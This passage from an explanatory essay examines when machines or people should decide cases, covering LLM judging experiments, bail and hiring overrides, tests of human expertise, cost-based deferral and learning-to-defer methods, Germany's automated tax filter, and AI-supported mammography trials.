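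In Moor's terms, the experiment scored a fuzzy standard as if it were a clear one. The perfect score is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply Wyoming's rule. In the South Dakota cases, it shows that GPT-5 applied the standard as the people who wrote the answer key did, so the reasons it gave also need checking. Posner and Saran read its opinions and found them clear and accurate in every case.

They can't tell from this whether those reasons produced the decisions. Posner said in a lecture, reported by the University of Chicago Law School, that it was not clear that the reasons models give are the real motivations for their decisions. It is also unclear whether the judges who never mentioned sympathy gave their real reasons. A tester can learn more by changing the fact described as decisive in an opinion and running the case again. If the decision stays the same, that fact was probably not decisive.

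A larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rules against justice in the particular case, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the rules. Requiring them to give reasons made little difference. Newer models have since overtaken all three and may strike a better balance. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were more formalist than most of the older models in the car accident case, which suggests that greater ability alone may not produce that balance.

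Models also sentenced more consistently than judges in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper treats these results as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

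That conclusion is too strong. Suppose five judges would give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that answered "nine years" without reading the file would differ from it by only 1 year. With only two cases, it is hard to tell whether a program has good judgment or just picks moderate numbers.

### Whether consistency is a merit

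Consistency supports equality, predictability and legitimacy, as an article in the National Law Review points out. A defendant whose sentence depends on which judge hears the case has good reason to complain. A machine that always gives the same answer to the same file would be a clear improvement on a process in which the decision on one asylum claim affects the decision on the next.

A machine's consistency is less clearly an improvement if it also gives the same answer to files that differ in ways the standard was meant to account for. Lawmakers often choose a standard because they want somebody to consider circumstances they couldn't list. A machine that turns the standard into a fixed rule loses that benefit, even though it looks more reliable in a test that measures only how much its answers vary.

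Posner and Saran go further and defend some departures from clear law. They argue that judges who bend a rule to avoid an absurd or unpopular result may help maintain public confidence in the courts. Many of the New York judges in the bail study considered the seriousness of the charge, although state law required them to consider only the risk of flight. On this view, they were doing a normal part of their job. Formalists would answer that the legislature had deliberately excluded that factor, and that people went to jail because judges disagreed. This reply is stronger where lawmakers wrote a rule, as in Wyoming, than where they left room for judgment, as in South Dakota.

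Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like a law student and nobody thinks students make better judges. That doesn't quite follow, because students might be better at ignoring a defendant's charm even though they lack many other things a judge needs, such as experience of running a trial.

Consistency can also hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of judges would decide a certain kind of close case for the tenant and 40% for the landlord, so that landlords now win two such cases in five. If a single model decided them all and always gave the majority answer, landlords would win none, and appeal courts would no longer see the conflicting decisions that show them the law is unsettled. For close calls, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

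Different models can each give consistent answers that contradict one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. An organisation that adopts one of these models also adopts its answer to a question on which lawyers disagree. It may not notice, because legal analysis from a language model has a "seeming neutrality" (Coan and Surden, 2025). Running the same cases through several models before choosing one would at least reveal the disagreement.

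## Information that never reaches the machine

A machine may interpret a standard just as people would and still decide wrongly because it lacks a fact that matters. A taxi-licensing program may have an applicant's full criminal record but not what his last employer could say about him. Such facts are called uncommunicable information, meaning that they bear on the decision and a person knows them, but they don't reach the machine as data. They are one of the main reasons for letting people override machines, though the strength of that reason depends on how often people have such facts and how well they use them.

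### Why facts fail to arrive

Some knowledge stays with a person because they can't put it into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Most people, for example, can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but can't explain how.

Statistical prediction makes it much less of an obstacle to automation that people can't explain some of their skills. A radiologist may be unable to say why a shadow on an X-ray looks wrong, but a program can be trained on that image and thousands like it. Tacit skill prevents automation mainly when the person is responding to something no sensor records, such as how a patient's abdomen feels under the hand.

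Other facts could go into a record, but nobody puts them there. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek called this kind of information "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" and argued that a central planner could never collect all of it. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely. An emergency doctor can ask whether a patient takes them, but the hospital may have no record of it if the patient has rarely seen a doctor.

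Better sensors and longer forms help most with facts of this sort. But every extra question takes up the time of everyone who fills in the form, so a question that matters in one case out of ten thousand is rarely worth asking. Language models reduce this burden because they can read free text. A form can end by asking whether there is anything else the agency should know, and the model can use the answer.

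People also hold some facts back from anyone they don't trust. A patient may tell a nurse about heavy drinking but leave it off a form that an insurer might see. Adding sensors can make this worse, since people may say less when they know a machine is recording them. A language model could make people more or less willing to speak openly. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people who thought a computer was running an on-screen interviewer were less afraid to disclose things than those who thought a person was. That helps with embarrassment but does little for someone who fears what an agency will do with the answer.

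### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the case for formulas over experts, also gave the standard example of when to abandon a formula. Suppose a formula uses facts about a professor to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare in past cases for their weight to be estimated. But a broken leg is easy to verify, and nobody doubts its effect.

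People see too many exceptions to a formula. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and the psychologist David Faust wrote in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula seemed to make more wrong corrections than right ones.

A person who spots every broken leg can still make the predictions worse by overriding the formula too often. Suppose that over 1,000 evenings, a broken leg makes the formula wrong on 10, and it is right nine times out of ten on the other 990. It makes 10 + 99 = 109 mistakes. A person who overrides it on just those 10 evenings cuts the total to 99. If the same person also overrides it on 90 ordinary evenings, the formula would have been right on 81 of them. The total rises to 81 + 90 = 171 mistakes, where the 90 are the formula's own mistakes on the 900 ordinary evenings left to it.

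Overriding a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Here it would have been wrong in 19 out of 100. This condition is harder to meet when the formula is more accurate.

### Testing whether a person knows more

Comparing a person's accuracy with a machine's can't show whether the person has information the machine lacks. A doctor may know something important that a formula leaves out, but handle the rest of the file badly and be less accurate than the formula overall.

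Alur and colleagues ask a different question. Let X be the machine's data about a case, Y the outcome and Ŷ the person's judgment. The person adds nothing if

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that, among cases with the same X, the outcome is equally likely whatever the person decided. Take 100 patients with identical records, of whom 40 turn out to need hospital care, and a doctor who admits 50. If 20 of the 50 admitted patients need care and so do 20 of the 50 sent home, the doctor's choice carried no information. If the split is 30 and 10, the doctor noticed something that isn't in the records.

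The test can detect the use of facts outside X, but it can't detect tacit skill in reading X. Someone who responds only to X, even in ways they can't explain, treats identical records alike apart from random variation, and a program could in principle learn to do the same.

Real data rarely contain 100 identical records, so Alur and colleagues work with pairs:

1. Match each case with another whose data are identical, or as close as possible.
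2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two human decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the mistakes in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often a shuffled set has as few mistakes as the real one.

If people know nothing beyond X, swapping their decisions between cases with the same X should make no difference on average. If almost every swap makes the results worse, they were using information outside X.

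The researchers applied this to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The machine was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for signs such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

| Who or what decided | Admitted, of all patients | Admitted, of those with a bad outcome | Sent home, of the rest | Correct decisions |
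|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

There is very strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score's inputs left out, even though they look no better than the score, and arguably worse. In 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. Chance alone would almost never produce such an uneven split. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, often because the doctors, who admit 86% of patients, had admitted both.

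The result applies only to those nine inputs. They exclude the patient's age, for instance, which any hospital computer could supply, so a program with more data might capture part of what the doctors knew. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. That is fairly safe here, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs urgent treatment.

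### Information that changes no decision

Alur and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone can't justify automating a prediction. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) reply that extra information can't by itself justify keeping a person, because information has value only if it would change what somebody does.

Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of disease, but a radiologist could divide them into 40 with a 70% risk and 60 with a 20% risk. If treating a well patient is as bad as leaving an ill one untreated, the hospital should treat anyone whose risk is above 50%. Using the program alone, it treats nobody and is right 60 times. With the radiologist's help, it treats the group of 40, of whom 28 are ill, and leaves the group of 60, of whom 48 are well. It is then right 76 times.

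Suppose missing a disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy person. The threshold for treatment falls to a one in six chance of disease, and the hospital treats all 100 patients with or without the radiologist. If treating a healthy person is instead five times as bad as missing a disease, the threshold rises to five in six, and the hospital treats none of them with or without the radiologist. The radiologist has the same information in all three situations, but it changes who gets treated only in the first.

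In general, the value of asking the person is the average, over everything the person might report, of

(reward from the best action given the report) − (reward from the machine's action given the report).

Shah and colleagues call this quantity boundary regret and give a computer-checked proof of the result. In the example, boundary regret is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16, or 16 more correct decisions per 100 patients.

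They then estimated it for five radiologists and an image-reading program on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists' readings improved the program's predictions substantially. When the two kinds of mistake were equally bad, only about 11% of the cases with the sharpest disagreement between reader and program had no estimated decision value. When false alarms were five times as bad, the figure was 97%. (The researchers had no independent diagnosis and used the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth.)

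### What happens when people override

A person can have useful information that would change the decision and still do harm by acting on it. Evidence on this comes from workplaces where people see a machine's advice and are free to reject it.

In one large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, bail judges received a report on each defendant with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence.

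A judge might override the score only because she is more lenient than its designers, which wouldn't mean she predicts misconduct poorly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores. As in the New York bail study, judges were assigned almost at random, which helped the researchers make up for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct of the people she released, then extended the line to estimate the misconduct if a judge released everyone.

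At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random, so the people they jailed were less risky on average than the people they released. These shares are rough. The 90% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so anywhere from almost none to a fifth of judges could have beaten the algorithm.

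The judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Most of the extra information they had was therefore already on paper, such as a note that the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness, but the algorithm didn't use it. The study is weaker evidence about what a judge might learn from a proper conversation.

Managers who hired against a test's advice also did badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that were filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and 445 managers could use or ignore the rating. The paper counted an exception when a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. It judged the results mainly by how long workers stayed, because the typical worker left after 99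 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training.

Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The firms' data didn't include job offers, so a green applicant who turned down a job looks the same as one the manager rejected. That may explain some of this, but the pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with the reds chosen ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead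 of them, a gap too small to be sure of. There was no sign that managers were giving up long service for faster work.

### Why a few people gain and most lose

The better and worse bail judges had similar politics and years of experience, overrode the score about equally often, and used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

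The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built a second formula to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the formula that imitated them, so whatever they added improved their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than their formula, as had the experts in Dawes's studies.

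Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence about the weaker judges' mistakes. These judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts risk poorly, and too little to aggravating factors that predict it well. After hearing a case in which someone on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and misconduct did not fall. In a survey, weaker judges placed more importance on race, while better ones placed more on mental health, drug use and money.

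Having more at stake doesn't seem to fix this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote.

A radiology experiment comes closest to separating the value of the information from the mistakes people make with it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, a program's estimates, both or neither. The program had never used clinical histories, partly because privacy law requires someone to check the text by hand before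 researchers can use it for training.

Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to those of five senior specialists. Seeing the program's estimates did not improve the radiologists' own on average, although the program alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The program's estimates helped when they showed that a disease was very unlikely, but made the radiologists less accurate when they were uncertain. The specialists had also seen the histories, so the experiment can't rule out that the history sometimes led everyone to the same wrong answer.

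The radiologists made two errors in combining the evidence. They gave the program too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, or odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the image multiplies those odds by four. The radiologist sees the shadow and raises the estimate to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The program, using the same shadow, also reports 50%. Its report adds no new evidence, so the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by four again and gets 80%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model this double counting mathematically to work out when advice helps people and when it impairs them.

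People are also overconfident in what they know. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people to judge whether statements were true, with help from a language model. The participants gave the model about the right weight but overestimated their own information, so they moved too little towards the model's answer. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the older GPT-4o, the best mix of people and machine would be only negligibly more accurate than the machine alone. But fact-checking relies on public knowledge. When a decision depends on a private fact, such as whether a particular patient takes blood thinners, even a better model won't have that information unless someone provides it.

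People also have trouble learning from their overrides. A judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether that person would have come to court, and a manager rarely sees how a rejected applicant would have turned out. Someone who sees exceptions to the machine's rule everywhere may go for years without evidence of the mistake.

### A duty to consider what the procedure misses

German agencies must investigate the facts of a case themselves, and lawmakers worried that automation would weaken this duty. In 2017 they added a sentence to section 24(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act. If an authority uses automatic equipment to issue a decision, it must consider any facts reported by the party that matter in the individual case and that the automated procedure would not detect.

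In *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain that the duty covers only facts that may affect the result. Without that limit, an official would have to look at every irrelevant remark, and automation would save little. A Robodebt recipient who had reported losing a job halfway through the year would have had a strong claim under such a rule, because the averaging left out the date of the job loss.

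The welfare code contains a similar rule. Tax law goes further by letting taxpayers fill in a special section of the return to ask for an official to handle the case. The tax office's software also picks out unusual returns for a manual check, and staff choose others at random. The general and welfare codes don't specify how someone should raise a fact that the form leaves out.

The duty works best for Hayek's kind of knowledge, facts that could be on record but aren't. It depends on people realising that a fact matters and being willing to report it, so it helps less when a claimant is afraid to put something in writing. Bavaria's 2022 digitalisation law deals with this more directly by requiring an authority that fully automates a procedure to offer non-digital advice and hearings as well, and to make the contact details easy to find.

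## Sorting cases by doubt and by the cost of error

In German tax offices, software settles some income tax returns by itself and leaves the rest to officials. Passing a case to a person in this way is called deferral. It lets an organisation automate only some decisions of a given type, but the organisation then needs a rule for choosing which ones.

### The cost rule

One such rule compares the average cost of a case when the machine decides it with the average cost when a person does. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of the person's time. Let m be the chance that the machine gets the case wrong and h the chance that the person does. Leaving the case to the machine costs mL, ignoring a few cents of computing. Giving it to the person costs c + hL, since people make mistakes too. The machine should decide when mL is no more than c + hL, which means

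(m − h)L ≤ c.

The left side is the extra damage from the machine's mistakes, and the right side is the money saved. Solving for m gives the highest chance of error worth accepting:

m ≤ h + c/L.

Suppose a person costs $20 a case and gets 3% of cases wrong. If an error costs $1,000, the machine may decide any case in which its own chance of error is at most 0.03 + 20/1,000 = 5%. If an error costs $50,000, the limit falls to 0.03 + 20/50,000 = 3.04%. The machine can therefore be less accurate than the person and still be the better choice, but the allowed gap shrinks as errors become more expensive.

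The limit never falls below the person's own error rate, however serious the error. An organisation that ignored human mistakes and set h to zero would get a limit of 0.04% in the second example. It would then send people many cases that the machine was more likely to get right.

The cost of an error can also depend on which way the decision goes. A benefits agency that wrongly approves a $1,000 payment loses $1,000. If it wrongly refuses one, a family might lose its home, which the agency could count as a loss of $50,000. With a 4% chance of error, the machine could approve a claim by itself but would have to refer a refusal to a person.

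### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow published the classic version of this idea in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could "reject" an input instead of classifying it. His rule leaves out mistakes made by whoever handles the rejected cases, and it counts each rejection as a fraction, r, of an error. The machine gives the most likely answer if its probability is above 1 − r, and otherwise rejects the case. With r = 0.2, it answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and rejects the cases in between.

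*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on, not its exact probability. In this example, it answers yes whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

The cost of rejecting, r, can also differ from case to case, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Setting r to h + c/L for each case accounts for human mistakes and turns Chow's rule into the cost rule. With the $1,000 error above, r is 0.05, so the machine answers only when it is at least 95% sure.

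### Cases where a person helps most

Chow's original rule sends people the cases that are hardest for the machine, but some of them may be just as hard for people. The invented figures below show the chance of error on three photographs of a patient's eye.

| Photograph | Machine | Doctor | Change in errors if the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too blurred to read | 30% | 30% | None |
| Unusual but distinctive damage | 10% | 2% | 8 points fewer |
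| Clear and healthy | 1% | 2% | 1 point more |

A hospital that sorted by the machine's doubt would send the blurred photograph to the doctor first and gain nothing.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) sorted cases by the doctor's chance of error minus the machine's. The cases were photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The decision was whether the patient needed to see a specialist. Several doctors graded each test photograph separately, then a group discussed it and agreed on a grade, which the researchers treated as correct.

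A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, made the machine's decisions. To estimate who was likely to be wrong, one smaller network learned to predict when doctors would disagree with one another, and a second learned to predict when the main network would disagree with the doctors. The researchers gave the machine the photographs on which it had the greatest advantage over the doctors and divided the doctors' time equally among the rest.

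Doctors working alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time, and the machine was wrong about 4% of the time when it decided every case. The best split of cases between them reduced errors to about 3.5%. The machine was more likely than the doctors to be wrong on only about 5% of the photographs, so better matching of cases accounts for only part of the gain. Another part came from extra opinions, because doctors had fewer photographs to read and several could look at each one. The true error rate may be slightly higher than 3.5%, because the researchers tried many splits and reported the best.

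Sorting cases by the machine's doubt, a much simpler method, also beat both the doctors and the machine, though it worked less well than using the two extra networks. This doubt is measured by p(1 − p), where p is the machine's estimated probability of disease, and is greatest when p is 0.5. Sorting by the true difference in error, which nobody would know in practice, worked far better than either method. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better predictions of whether the doctors or the machine will be wrong might now do more good than small improvements in diagnosis.

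The machine also made no mistakes on a large share of the photographs, 35% when they were sorted by doubt and 44% when they were sorted with the two networks. A hospital that considered a machine's error a hundred times worse than a doctor's could therefore still automate many cases. It would need a large test first, because a machine with a true error rate of 0.6% has about a 5% chance of getting through 500 cases without a mistake.

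### Learning to defer

In the eye study, the researchers first trained a machine to diagnose every case and then decided which cases to take away from it. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel combined these steps in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced a method called learning to defer. The machine learns from both the correct answers and the person's past decisions. It can then focus on the cases it will keep, and keep more of those where the person tends to be inaccurate or biased.

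Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "pass this to the person" as one more answer the machine could give. For each training case, their basic method penalises the machine by

−log q(correct answer) − a × log q(defer),

where each q is the weight the machine puts on an option, the weights add up to 1, and a is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The first term pushes the machine towards the correct answer. The second pushes it towards deferring on the kinds of cases that the person gets right.

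With enough data, the weight of each answer becomes proportional to its probability, and the weight of deferring to the person's chance of being right. Suppose a scan has a 60% chance of showing disease and a 40% chance of being healthy, and the radiologist is right about 80% of such scans. These numbers add up to 1.8, so the weights are 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 for disease, 0.4/1.8 = 0.22 for healthy and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for deferring. The machine defers because that option has the largest weight. If the radiologist were right about only half of such scans, the machine would answer "disease" despite a 40% chance of being wrong. This is the cost rule with free human time, since the machine defers exactly when m is greater than h.

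Mozannar and Sontag proved that their method is consistent, which roughly means that it finds the best division of cases given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Real models are more limited, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that this method and several later ones are not guaranteed to find a perfect division of cases, even when the chosen type of model could represent one.

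Recent work covers workplaces with more than one expert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds a limit on the cost of consulting them, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the available experts to change. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the machine can also give the chosen expert extra information. These methods all need some evidence of how well each expert does on different kinds of cases, but a new employee has no record. A 2024 method by Tailor and colleagues, learning to defer to a population, tries to adapt to a new person from a small sample of their decisions.

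### What the formula leaves out

How well the cost rule works depends on how accurately it estimates m. A machine's scores are well calibrated if it is wrong in about 2% of the cases to which it gives a 2% chance of error, and likewise for other scores. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and Raghu and colleagues had to convert their network's scores before they could compare its errors with the doctors'.

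Overconfidence does the most damage when errors are expensive. Suppose the machine's estimated chance of error is 2% but the true chance is 6%, while the person still costs $20 and is wrong 3% of the time. With a $1,000 error, automating the case costs $60 on average, compared with $50 for leaving it to the person. With a $50,000 error, automating costs $3,000, compared with $1,520. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs badly when its probabilities are far from the truth and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer.

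Confidence scores are least trustworthy on unfamiliar cases. A program that has learned to sort adults' X-rays into healthy and diseased will still choose one of those answers when it receives a child's X-ray, or a picture of a dog, and may give that answer a high score. Developers can add a separate check that sends anything unlike the training cases to a person, whatever the score.

The rule also applies to each case separately, as if someone were always available to take it. If 500 cases a day exceed the limit and staff can handle only 200, the office has to rank them. It should start with the cases where a person prevents the most damage per minute, measured as (m − h)L divided by the time the case takes. A ten-minute case that saves $100 on average should come before a 100-minute case that saves $500. If the office sends staff more cases than they can handle, they may rush and make more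 mistakes, which raises h.

Some harms, such as a death, can't be undone the way an agency can repay money it wrongly took, so they don't fit well into an average. Setting L very high doesn't fully solve this, because the rule still assigns the case to the machine once m is no greater than h. An organisation might prefer to require a second opinion on every such case. But deferring can also cause harm. A patient having a stroke may suffer permanent damage while waiting for a specialist, so the cost of deferral has to include delay as well as wages.

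The rule also doesn't distinguish scattered errors from one error repeated thousands of times. Suppose a machine decides 100,000 cases, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. It will make about 1,000 errors, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the program contains a flaw that makes every decision wrong. The average is still 1,000 errors, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000. Robodebt was much closer to the second situation, because the same faulty calculation produced a large share of its debts.

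Deferral can hide such a flaw, because people never see the cases about which the machine is wrongly confident. The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cases the machine would have decided alone. If it gets 1% of those cases wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only if the checkers can recognise the error.

### The German tax filter

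Germany's tax offices combine deferral with random checks. Since 2017 they have been able to issue an income tax assessment without any official considering the return. As mentioned earlier, officials still handle returns picked out by the software, by a random check or at the taxpayer's request. (Income tax suits this arrangement partly because assessing it involves little discretion, which, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain, German law generally doesn't allow a machine to exercise.)

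*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state auditors of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes the software. A filter checks for signs that the state might lose tax, such as an item the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure very different from last year's. If it finds none, the office can send out the assessment automatically. Otherwise, it produces notes on what to check, and officials normally look only at those points. This saves officials' time, because the filter often defers a few questions to them instead of a whole return. Flagging new items and large changes also helps with unfamiliar cases.

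Random checks look for problems the filter misses. The law has required them since a 2016 reform, and officials must examine the whole return, including parts the filter did not flag. Rhineland-Palatinate cut the share of returns it selects from 3% to 2% from the 2018 tax year, matching other states. At more than 1.3 million assessments a year, that is still about 26,000 returns.

The checks were not thorough enough. The auditors examined 488 assessments from the random sample and found faults in how officials had handled 293 of them, or 60%. The state lost more than €175,000 in tax as a result, an average of about €360 for each assessment in the sample. Officials investigated the taxpayer's claims in only one case out of five. Even when a figure looked doubtful, they sometimes did not check simple facts such as the distance between home and work.

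This also made it hard to know how well the filter worked. The federal and state working groups that adjust it rely mainly on the random sample, so they would not learn of a risk that both the filter and the officials missed. Offices had also recorded taxpayers' figures incorrectly in almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, often under the wrong code. A filter can't reliably compare this year's figure with last year's if they are recorded under different codes. The state's tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it introduced new training, and that results were improving.

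The taxpayer's request covers facts that neither the filter nor a random check is likely to reveal. It matters even more because the filter's technical details are secret, as *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* notes. Secrecy makes it harder for people to keep their claims just below the level that triggers a check, but also harder for outsiders to notice if the filter is unfair.

The share of returns that the software handles alone has risen steadily. In Berlin it rose from 4.35% in 2016 to 25.34% in 2024, according to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025), a written answer to a member of the city's parliament. Among the ordinary district offices, it ranged from about 20% in Zehlendorf to 33% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf. Zehlendorf is a wealthy area, so its residents may have more complicated returns.

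Berlin's government also explained that new tax laws often require officials to do some of the work by hand until the software is updated. That is safer than what happened in Australia, where a program kept cancelling unemployment payments under a law that parliament had already changed.

In Baden-Württemberg, the software handled 18% of tax returns alone in 2025. Members of the state parliament understood the finance minister to have said that AI was processing these returns, but the ministry replied that the state's filter uses no AI (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026).

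### Letting AI sort or clear mammograms

Breast cancer screening is well suited to deferral because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer (*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*). Yet many programmes have two radiologists read every scan. In Germany they work independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

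AI can reduce this work by deciding how many people look at each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

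The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that, in earlier results, this approach reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. The final results covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The rate of these cancers is a better test of whether the AI caused dangerous scans to get too little attention. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

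AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* makes the reduction sound more certain than it is. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial mainly tested whether reading mammograms with AI was acceptably close to ordinary reading or better, and it was.

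A Spanish study called AITIC went further and let the AI clear low-risk scans with no radiologist looking at them. Two radiologists read the rest, with the AI's help. The study included 31,301 women, and about two-thirds of the scans needed no radiologist, as AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports. The study's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), compares the results with standard double reading:

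| Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | 63.6% lower |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.3 instead of 6.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 14.8% more |

The AI strategy increased recalls enough to fail the study's test on that measure. The increase came from ordinary digital mammograms, where the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, detection and recall rates stayed about the same.

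In AITIC, the AI both removed low-risk scans and helped radiologists read the rest. The extra cancers can only have been found in the scans that radiologists still read, so the higher total doesn't rule out that the AI cleared some scans with cancers that two radiologists would have found.

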